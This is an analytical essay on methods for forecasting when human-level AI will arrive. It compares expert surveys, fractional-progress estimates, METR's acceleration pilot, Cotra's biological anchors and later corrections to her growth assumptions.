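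Participants may have based their FAOL date on the hard job they had just imagined, and the changes from 2022 to 2023 offer some support for this. Among those given fixed probabilities, and excluding the most extreme answers, the average wait for a 50% chance of FAOL fell by 38 years. The wait for the last occupation fell by 32 years, and the wait for HLMI by only 12. This evidence is weak, though, because anything that shortened all waits by a similar percentage would also have taken the most years off the longest ones.

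**A difference in definition.** Participants may have read "every task" loosely, as nearly every task, and "all occupations" literally. The last few per cent of tasks could then take decades to automate. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median participant thought AI could already automate 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do. The median forecasts gave an even chance of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50. On those forecasts, going from 90% to 99% would take as long as going from 21.5% to 90%.

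The survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests the opposite. It asked most participants when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human. The median answer was 2060, which was no earlier than the median in 2016, when the question covered every task. Participants may have paid little attention to the percentage, or a shift in views over the three years between the surveys may have hidden its effect.

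A changed picture of the remaining work seems the best of the three explanations, since it predicts the direction of the gap and the surveys contain an obvious cause. But 2116 is not necessarily the better date. Naming jobs can remind people of work they had forgotten, but it can also lead them to count obstacles that machines will avoid, as Bar-Hillel did with his encyclopaedia. When participants named the last occupation to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, which includes their own profession and programming, where AI has since advanced quickly.

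Most readers see only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only the HLMI date.

### Whether and when

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same people through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions.

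In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute split the AGI question in two. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave a date on the assumption that this happens. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to beat 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote to the institute's summary gives another definition, with top human performance as the standard.)

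The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

Splitting the question let the panel's experts state separately any doubt that AGI will ever arrive. A plain date question often distorts that doubt because it gives people no good way to express it. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, and Zhang and colleagues note that a gamma distribution always reaches 100% eventually, whatever the participant believes.

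But quoting only the 2050 median leaves out the 20% chance that its condition isn't met. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the conditional median. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two questions rather than each respondent's own two answers.

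Neither half of the question separates the pace of research from the amount of research remaining. One expert might give AGI only an 80% chance because governments could halt development, which would bring the pace close to zero. Another might give the same 80% because AGI could need discoveries that take more than a century. The conditional date also doesn't show how much of an expert's estimate depends on pace and how much on remaining research.

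In the same wave, the institute asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The answers could help separate uncertainty about the pace of research from uncertainty about how much research remains. Chip supply, investment and regulation mainly affect the pace, while an ability that current methods can't produce would require more research. Sorting each panellist's answers this way and comparing them with their date would show which kind of doubt goes with late dates. The institute's published highlights include the dates but not the answers about factors.

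### The dispute over the scenarios

An earlier LEAP question shows how easily a survey can mix up progress with the starting point. In the first wave, in 2025, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, originally reported that experts on average gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

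Critics objected that the slow scenario was not slow. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and make songs as good as a major label's. Household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists who expected less progress than this had no scenario to choose.

One of the report's authors replied that panellists had to choose the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author added that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Even if the question is logically sound, the answers are hard to interpret, because two panellists could expect the same progress by 2030 but choose different scenarios if they disagreed about what AI could do in 2025. The institute had tested a version with a section on current abilities, but longer questionnaires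 tire people and make their answers worse.

The other criticism was that the institute had reported expected vote shares as probabilities. It had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" answers 30% whether they are 99% sure of that share or only 51% sure. The institute corrected both the report and the launch post, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the rapid scenario fits best. The later AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

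### Asking about acceleration directly

A survey can also ask about pace without asking when anything will arrive. Grace and colleagues asked participants whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. In 2023, 60% said the second half. The median participant also gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI. In a 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters about acceleration before HLMI.

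The main question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in those six years, and the same acceleration would mean another millionfold growth in two years.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought physical computing power was unlikely to grow much faster. They saw more room for acceleration in post-training, the improvements developers make to a model after its initial training.

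METR then asked how the answers would change if AI turned out to do better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%. So the groups seem to have disagreed mostly about whether AI would become that capable by 2027, and less about what would happen to the pace afterwards. This wasn't visible in the original percentages. The experts' median hardly moved, which is odd because evidence that AI is better at research should make acceleration more likely. They may already have expected the result, or the median of eight people may be unreliable.

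The two groups remained far apart on what acceleration would lead to. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. Judging by their written reasons, this was because the experts generally took threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on that and doubted that AGI would have such effects anyway. Even when they assumed the same pace, the groups disagreed about how far it would take the field.

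METR presents all of this as only suggestive. Some participants seem to have understood the terms differently, and participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The definition of effective compute also relies on an imaginary panel of experts to decide when two very different systems are equally capable. But the pilot shows that people can answer a question about pace, and that asking for forecasts under a well-chosen condition can show where people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute used conditions again in LEAP's ninth wave, when it asked for some risk forecasts under stated scenarios of AI progress (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

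### Questions that would separate the two

A survey could measure pace and remaining work separately by adding a few questions to the usual one. They might run like this, with the same definition of the milestone throughout:

1. *Remaining work.* Suppose AI research continued at exactly the average pace of the past twelve months. How many years would it take to reach the milestone? Give a number that you think has a 10% chance of being enough, then one with a 50% chance and one with a 90% chance.
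2. *Research pace.* How fast will AI research advance, on average, between now and the milestone, as a multiple of its pace over the past twelve months? Give your 10%, 50% and 90% values.
3. *Unlisted work.* List the main things AI still can't do that the milestone requires. If researchers achieved everything on your list and nothing else, how likely is it that the milestone would have arrived?
4. *Connection.* Suppose you learned that the pace over the next two years would be double your median estimate. How would you change your answer to the first question?
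5. *Date.* In what year do you think the milestone will have a 50% chance of having arrived?

The first two answers imply a date, which the researchers can compare with the fifth. Someone who thinks twenty years of work remain and expects the pace to double should name a year about a decade away. If that person writes 2060, they should reconsider at least one of the answers. The third question measures how confident participants are that their list of missing abilities is complete, which a date can't show. A participant who lists six missing abilities but gives only a 40% chance that they would be enough thinks that other, unlisted work is probably needed.

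These questions would also have weaknesses. Participants disagree about the present pace, so "the past twelve months" would mean different things to different people unless the survey supplied a measurement. Anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development would find the second question hard to answer. People whose estimates of the time remaining double when the question changes form may be just as inconsistent about pace or remaining work, so the survey would still have to randomly vary the wording.

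Randomizing the order of tasks could also help to explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Half of the participants could list the remaining work before estimating it, and the other half afterwards. If the people who list first give much longer estimates, while both groups expect the same pace, then listing the work makes people notice more of it. AI Impacts could run a simpler version with its existing questionnaire by putting the questions about truck drivers, surgeons and the last occupation before the HLMI question for a random half of participants.

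## Expert surveys that ask how far the field has come

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, began asking AI researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the past twenty years, and whether progress was speeding up. These questions separate pace from remaining work. Hanson, who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, wanted answers from people with about twenty years in their subfield.

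Simple division turns an answer into a waiting time. A subfield that covered 5% of the distance in twenty years needs 400 years for the whole of it, of which 380 remain. At 10% the total is 200 years and 180 remain. Hanson guessed 5–10% for his own area, probability, and colleagues at a 2012 conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked others at workshops and talks, about fifteen people in all. These are some of their answers:

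| Subfield | Researcher | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | No answer recorded |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | No answer recorded |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster |
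| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slower |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster in the last five years |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | No answer recorded |

Hanson asked people to judge each subfield as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. Otherwise, they could have defined it in hindsight as whatever had gone well.

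AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts the median of these answers at 372 years from 2020, the same figure that a single answer of 5% in 2012 implies.

### A larger survey and a much shorter wait

AI Impacts put a version of the question into its 2016 survey of machine-learning authors, alongside the questions about dates. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and pictured three levels of progress: A, where the area was when they started; B, where it was now; and C, where software would have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks the area studies. They then estimated how much of the way from A to C the area had come. AI Impacts extended each answer in a straight line:

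| Respondents | Number | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 years |
| Everyone in 2016 | 107 | 36 years |
| At least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| Answered for machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 years |
| Answered for a narrower subfield | 70 | 44 years |

The last two groups add up to more than 107 people, so they must overlap or contain a counting error. Their medians are also strange, because machine learning as a whole could hardly reach human level 12 years before its typical subfield does.

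Experience explains part of the gap between 36 and 372 years. Someone who started in 2011 and thought the area had come 15% of the way implied a wait of 24 years from 2020. Someone who started in 1996 had to say 42% to imply the same wait. If people tend to give modest round numbers however long they have worked, veterans' answers will imply longer waits. The gap could also reflect a real difference in what the two groups saw. If most of the progress was recent, newcomers saw only the fast years, while veterans averaged them with slow ones. Which group's estimate is the better guide would then depend on whether the fast years continue.

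Even the veterans' 142 years is well below 372, though it comes from eight people. The two samples also cover different subfields. Nobody in the 2016 sample named analogical reasoning or knowledge representation, and people who publish at machine-learning conferences work in the part of AI that was moving fastest. Timing may also matter, since Hanson collected most of his answers before 2016, and three of his last respondents said that progress had picked up only in the previous two to five years.

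AI Impacts kept the question about A, B and C in its 2022 questionnaire, but its summary of the results, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), omits the answers.

### Why the shares disagreed with the dates

Before the larger survey existed, Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that two groups of researchers had given estimates that could hardly both be right. Those who gave a date expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years. Those who estimated how far their subfields had come thought they had covered only 5–10% of the distance in twenty years, with little acceleration.

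One explanation Grace lists is that asking people for dates prompts them to take the inside view, which tends to be too optimistic, while asking about past progress prompts them to take the outside view. If so, the estimates of centuries based on past progress deserve more trust than the direct estimates of decades. Grace also considered that the small sample happened to consist of people from slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress, that Hanson's conversational method had drawn people towards his own opinion, and that either question might be hopelessly difficult.

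Hanson likewise calls his extrapolation an outside view, but only half of it is, because the 5% is a judgement rather than a recorded fact like the twenty years. To estimate that share, a researcher has to picture everything that human-level ability requires and decide how much of it there is, and anyone who misjudges the remaining work will get the share wrong.

The 2016 survey allowed a rough test because it asked both questions. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 40 years, or 36 years from 2020. AI Impacts notes that this is exactly the median wait implied by the shares. The answers to the two questions no longer conflicted, which suggests that the earlier conflict came mostly from Hanson's choice of respondents.

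The match may be luck, though, because other ways of asking for the date gave different answers. Also, 67% of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there. Anyone who expects this acceleration to continue should name an earlier date than a straight-line extrapolation gives.

### Progress at compound interest

Linear extrapolation assumes that a field progresses at a constant rate. The alignment researcher Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the AI forecasting researcher Carl Shulman, showed that this assumption leads to absurd conclusions.

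Xu starts with the example of one dollar in savings that grows by 10% a year, which takes about 241 years to become $10 billion. It reaches $1 billion, a tenth of the target, after 217 years, and the other nine tenths take only 24 more. A saver who reached $1 billion and multiplied the time so far by ten would expect the whole process to take 2,174 years, about nine times as long as it actually takes.

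The saver would do better to count factors of ten. The target is ten factors of ten away, and each takes about 24 years, so the saver is a tenth of the way there after reaching $10. Extrapolating from that in a straight line gives the correct answer of 241 years.

AI research has also run on growing inputs. Xu reckons that in the two decades behind Hanson's first answers, the computation available to researchers grew about a thousandfold. An extrapolation "at the past pace" therefore assumes that the growth goes on as well. Xu works out what 372 more years of it would mean:

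1. If the world economy grows by 3.5% a year and spending on the largest training run keeps up with it, spending rises by a factor of about 10⁵.
2. If the price of computation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar buys about 10⁴⁸ times as much.
3. Together these multiply the largest training run by 10⁵³. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP, so the run at the end of the 372 years would use about 10⁷⁶.

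All the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth could not power that many operations on ordinary computers, and evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation. Xu rejects the straight-line extrapolation because it exceeds physical limits. The veterans' figure of 142 years corresponds to 10⁴³ FLOP, which Xu calls more arguable but still extremely high.

Xu suggests instead that researchers' sense of progress will speed up as inputs grow, so that much of the distance will seem to be covered in the last few tenfold increases. For example, most people would put an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities well short of 90% of the way to human level, even though a human brain is only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's.

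The choice of scale can change the answer greatly. Suppose a subfield covered 5% of the distance while computation grew a thousandfold over twenty years, and computation keeps growing at that rate. If the share covered rises with the logarithm of computation, each further thousandfold increase adds another 5%, and 380 years remain. If it rises in proportion to computation, the remaining distance requires a further twentyfold increase, which takes less than nine years.

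Hanson's respondents give little support to the shorter figure. On that scale, 97% of the twenty years' progress would have come in the second decade, which they would almost certainly have noticed. Yet of the nine who commented on the pace, AI Impacts counts three who called it steady and two who saw it slowing. Grace suggests that people who think of progress as steady percentage growth may not call it acceleration. That is possible, but a scale between the two extremes fits the answers better than either.

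Inputs also grow much faster now. A thousandfold increase over twenty years is about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At fourfold a year, a thousandfold increase takes five years. Even someone who thinks a thousandfold increase brings only 5% of progress should therefore expect that 5% in less than twenty years, as long as companies can afford the growth.

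### Is computation the bottleneck?

A defender of the long estimates can reply that a lack of computing power may not be holding the field back. If nobody knows how to build AGI even with unlimited computing power, then the 10⁷⁶ FLOP figure is a by-product of waiting centuries for the ideas, and its size is not evidence against those estimates.

Researchers' opinions support this reply only in part. AI Impacts' 2022 survey asked how much less progress there would have been in the past with less of each input. The median respondent thought there would have been 60% less if hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, 50% less with half as much progress in algorithms, and 25% less with half as much researcher effort. Respondents gave hardware slightly more weight than algorithms, but they didn't think hardware alone was enough.

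The reply is especially awkward for Hanson, who has suggested that algorithms improve largely because faster hardware lets researchers explore more ideas.

Measuring research by people instead of computation doesn't remove the problem, since the number of researchers has been growing too. At the 11% a year that Davidson used for AI, 372 years would multiply the research workforce by about 10¹⁷. But this is weaker evidence than the figure for computation, because evolution shows that some amount of computation was enough to produce intelligence, and nobody has a comparable upper limit for the number of insights. Xu's argument is strong against anyone who thinks that roughly today's methods would be enough, given sufficient computation. For someone who expects that several ideas are missing, it gives a reason to doubt the straight line but doesn't show how much shorter the wait should be.

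### The subfields that looked furthest behind

The earliest answers are more than a decade old, so some can be compared with what happened. At a rate of 5% in twenty years, analogical reasoning would have moved between 2012 and 2026 only another 3.5% of the distance.

Mitchell's early research on analogy used letter-string puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to?" Language models can solve such puzzles, but they may have seen many like them in training, so in 2024 Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested people and models with a scrambled alphabet. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse.

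Newer models have largely overcome this. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on 1,200 puzzles each in a scrambled alphabet. Half used neighbouring letters and the harder half used letters two places apart. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the easier puzzles and 97% of the harder ones. People in an earlier study solved 51.5% of the harder kind, and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, solved only 29.5%. The study used one scrambled alphabet and six types of puzzle, a small part of what people do with analogies.

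Word analogies are a little closer to ordinary thought. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) compared completions from six models with answers people had given to the same items. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to...", models offered *shock*, which raters preferred to *chaos*, the best human answer. Raters scored five of the six models higher than people on average, though by less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The advantage vanished when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, because it came from the many poor answers that a few people gave.

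Chollet (2026) introduced a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard set-up and 99.9% with one that let it keep its earlier reasoning, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. With the second set-up, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won. It doesn't regard the result as AGI, since the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world. Still, a straight line through the scores up to March would have put this result very far in the future.

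Language has moved just as far. Cardie put progress in language at 20% in 2013, and Khoja and Hiscott wrote in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that language models broadly match or exceed most well-educated people at reading and writing. Progress in vision is less complete. They report that GPT-4o scored 44% on part of a spatial reasoning test in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 71% in August 2025, against a human average of 89%. The best models were barely better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible.

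Dollar's robotic grasping, at under 1%, may still deserve a low figure, given the lack of domestic robots that LeCun points to.

Mitchell and Cardie may still have judged the past correctly. Analogical reasoning may have come only 5% of the way by 2012, without acceleration, and then sped up enormously. Or the distance may have been much shorter than it looked. In either case, linear extrapolation failed, and its errors were largest in the subfields where general language models could be applied.

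### Whose scale, and which subfields?

The answers can be meaningfully combined only if respondents use the same scale, and Hanson's did not. The computer scientist Peter Norvig told him that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from "not usable to usable", which AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* could not convert to a percentage. Boi Faltings said that constraint satisfaction had passed human level before the twenty years began. Timothy Meese, who put early vision at 5%, studies human vision, so he may have been rating how well scientists understand human sight rather than progress in building machines that see.

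A deeper difficulty is that Hanson asks for the pace as a share of the distance to human level, so a mistake about where human level lies changes both the pace and the remaining work. The walker could measure her speed without the map, but she would need it to say that she had covered 5% of the route. If a researcher says 5% when the true figure is 8%, correcting the mistake reduces the remaining work only from 95% to 92%, but it shortens the wait from 380 years to 230.

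Measuring progress with a fixed set of tests removes the disagreement between survey respondents. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues divide human cognition into ten abilities, weight them equally, and score AI against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scored 57%. A straight line through the two scores reaches 95% around September 2028. Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, gives a 50% chance that AI will score 95% by the end of 2028.

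But both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from experience after training. That ability is worth ten points, so progress on the other nine can never take the total above 90%. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research to close most of the other gaps but think this one needs a breakthrough. The straight line reaches 95% in 2028 only if the breakthrough comes in time, and two scores of zero give no rate of progress from which to predict when it will come. Abilities with equal weights also don't necessarily take equal work to achieve, and the same is true of the steps between technology readiness levels. Tests also stop measuring progress once AI masters them, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), this has been happening within months to tests meant to last for years.

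Choosing the subfields causes errors in both directions. AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. That date is too early if AGI needs every subfield, including the slowest, and too late if a few fast subfields can do the work of the rest. For example, the models that solved letter-string analogy puzzles came out of general work on language, so counting analogy and language as separate distances would count some of the same work twice.

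The method cannot include work that belongs to no subfield. Hanson's rule of judging subfields as people conceived them twenty years earlier guards against definitions that overstate progress, but it also excludes anything newer. The 2016 survey let respondents name their own areas. The list that AI Impacts published includes "online learning" but not continual learning, which researchers were already working on in 2016 and which corresponds to the zero on memory storage. A survey cannot ask experts in a subfield that nobody has founded yet, so the calculation leaves out all the work that subfield requires.

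## Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) measured the remaining work by the number of FLOP needed to train a transformative AI system, rather than by asking researchers what share of the way their field had come. Because computation has a price and a long record of growth, she could estimate the remaining work and the research pace separately and then combine them.

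Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that probably held most of the money in AI safety, according to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). She asked when a developer could first afford to train a single transformative model. She therefore had to estimate how much computation the training would need with 2020 methods and how soon that amount would become affordable.

### Six guesses at the requirement

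The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra looked for ways to estimate the computation that produced it. She found no single best way and used six, which she called anchors. Each gives a wide distribution of possible computation requirements, and she weighted the six by how likely she thought each was to be roughly right.

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median requirement in FLOP | Weight |
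|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A brain-sized network with as few parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
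| Evolution | The computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs before reaching its peak, which is 10²⁴ FLOP if it performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds (32 years). That was only about ten times what DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system. Cotra thought this far too low, because GPT-3 had already been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text without having a transformative effect. She therefore raised the median a thousandfold. She then lowered the probability of any amount that companies could already afford, because if it were enough, somebody would probably have built the system by now. This raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

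For the evolution anchor, she treated the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm. She assumed that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Most of the weight is on the three horizon anchors. For these, Cotra estimated the cost of training a neural network about as powerful as a brain:

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

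She guessed that the network would need ten times the brain's speed, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, because network designs in 2020 were cruder than the brain's. At the ratio of computation to parameters typical of networks then, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. The number of data points needed rises almost in proportion to the number of parameters. If each data point lasts one second, training would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOP in total.

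The seconds per data point are the effective horizon length, which is how long a model has to act before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better. They can tell at once when the model predicts the next word, but they may have to wait for months when it runs a research project. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. At nine hours, the middle of the medium range, the multiplier is about 32,000, which gives 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. At a year, the multiplier is about 30 million.

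She saw arguments for both ends of the range. Evolution selected people partly for their ability to learn complicated skills over months and years, and a model might need to practise the same kind of learning. But quick approval from human trainers can substitute for a distant result, much as parents reward children for homework whose benefits come years later. Skills learned on short tasks might also carry over to long ones.

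The genome anchor assumes the long horizon but far fewer parameters, 750 million, because the genome that builds a brain is compact. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything like it, since they would have to cut the parameters of an ordinary network more than a millionfold.

### What a developer could pay for

Three trends make these amounts of computation more affordable over time. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

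A rough calculation with the medium-horizon anchor shows how these trends combine:

1. Around 2020, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. After two halvings of the price, a billion dollars in 2025 buys 4 × 10²⁶.
2. By 2040, spending has risen to about $180 billion and each dollar buys 64 times as much as in 2025. The largest run is now 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.
3. Spending then reaches its ceiling and grows only as fast as the economy, about 3% a year. By 2048, the largest run is 5 × 10³¹.
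4. If algorithms halve the requirement every three years from 2020, it falls from 3 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10³¹ over the same period.

The two amounts meet in 2048. Cotra's full model uses whole distributions and lets the trends level off gradually. Its median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's model gives an 8% chance that a transformative model will be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

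TAI could arrive later than the date when the training run becomes affordable, because a developer would also need suitable data and training environments and would have to solve any engineering problems. It could also arrive earlier if somebody found a cheaper route than one enormous training run. Cotra judged that these omitted factors roughly cancelled out around 2050, so she used the affordability date as her forecast for TAI.

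### One number for a wrong map

Cotra used a probability distribution for the compute requirement but a single path each for hardware prices and spending. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the distribution spans more than twenty orders of magnitude. Cotra also published aggressive and conservative versions of the forecast, with medians of 2040 and 2080, but the probabilities of 8%, 47% and 78% do not include that uncertainty about pace.

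The 10% weight on "none of these" is the only number in the model that allows for all of its anchors being wrong. It covers the possibility that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough to produce TAI with 2020 methods, in which case the model assumes no TAI this century. Cotra thought 10% was reasonable because machine learning had already beaten evolution by a wide margin at some tasks. AlphaStar, for example, took less computation to train than one second of evolutionary history, yet was far more capable than the first animals with neurons.

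She accepted that someone could defend a weight of 25%, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. If the other weights shrink in proportion, a weight of 25% would lower the chance by 2100 from 78% to 65% and move the median into the 2060s. A weight of 50% would lower the chance to 43%, leaving no median this century.

The reserve also excludes any unlisted work on data and environments, because Cotra defined it on the assumption that developers have the ones they need. It covers only the possibility that the estimated requirement is too low. To account for an estimate that is too high, the model relies on the lower anchors, all of which assume the methods of 2020.

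### Faster growth than the report assumed

By 2026, most forecasters who used this kind of model expected AGI well before 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) attributes the earlier dates to the pace. It relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch AI's measurements with the assumptions in the report and in a later model by Davidson. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the roughly 3.6-fold assumed.

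The biological anchors forecast was close on spending and hardware prices, so its projections more or less matched the boom in data centres. It left out the lengthening of training runs. Its big mistake was about algorithms, which made training about three times as efficient each year instead of the predicted 1.3 times. On a logarithmic scale, that mistake accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

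Cotra had based her figure mainly on one paper, which measured how much computation the best image-recognition networks of 2012 to 2019 needed in training to match AlexNet, the network that had started the deep-learning boom. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet, which is a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for TAI because she thought researchers could improve a narrow, well-measured task more easily than training for TAI.

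Later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Matching AlexNet had become easy compared with advancing the frontier, so Cotra's adjustment went in the wrong direction. But even the paper's unadjusted rate, about 1.7-fold a year, was far below threefold, so using it would not have corrected the forecast. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model.

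If the gap between GPT-3 and TAI is twelve orders of magnitude, closing it takes 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. If the estimated requirement is a thousand times too low, closing the gap takes another 5.4 years at the slower pace and 2.9 at the faster one.

The next table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor's median if it grew at a constant rate from GPT-3's roughly 10²³ FLOP in 2020.

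| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The long horizon requires ten million times as much computation as the short one, but the wait is less than twice as long. Because of exponential growth, an error in the estimate of the remaining research has relatively little effect on the forecast if it concerns only the amount of computation. An error in the growth rate has a much larger effect because it compounds every year.

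The table also shows that the difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold annual growth does not explain the whole error. At a steady 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would reach the medium-horizon anchor in 2041, eleven years before Cotra's median. Reaching it in 2052 would require average growth of only about 2.3-fold a year. Cotra expected fast growth at first and then a long slowdown as spending approached its ceiling, and that slowdown accounts for about a decade of her forecast. The years since 2020 have not tested it. No company can keep raising its spending severalfold each year indefinitely, so the dates in the right-hand column are probably too early for the higher anchors.

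### Adding feedback, and lowering the requirement

In 2023, Davidson extended the report to include AI that speeds up AI research. His model still measures progress in effective compute but treats automation as gradual. On his central estimate, going from AI that can do a fifth of economically valuable tasks to AI that can do all of them takes another four orders of magnitude of effective compute. During this period, AI takes over part of the work on chips and algorithms, and investors put in more money as they anticipate further advances. According to Alexander, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

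Feedback can't explain why AI progressed faster than the original report forecast, because AI had barely begun to speed up research while the error built up. Alexander reports that when Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030, close to what many forecasters now expect. He concludes that correcting the pace of computation and algorithms alone would have made the 2020 forecast look prescient.

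A 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model changed the growth rates and the compute requirement separately. The interactive version put full automation of the economy at around 2040. Faster growth alone moved that date to late 2034, and lowering the requirement alone, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, moved it to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028. The lower requirement was therefore at least as important as the faster pace.

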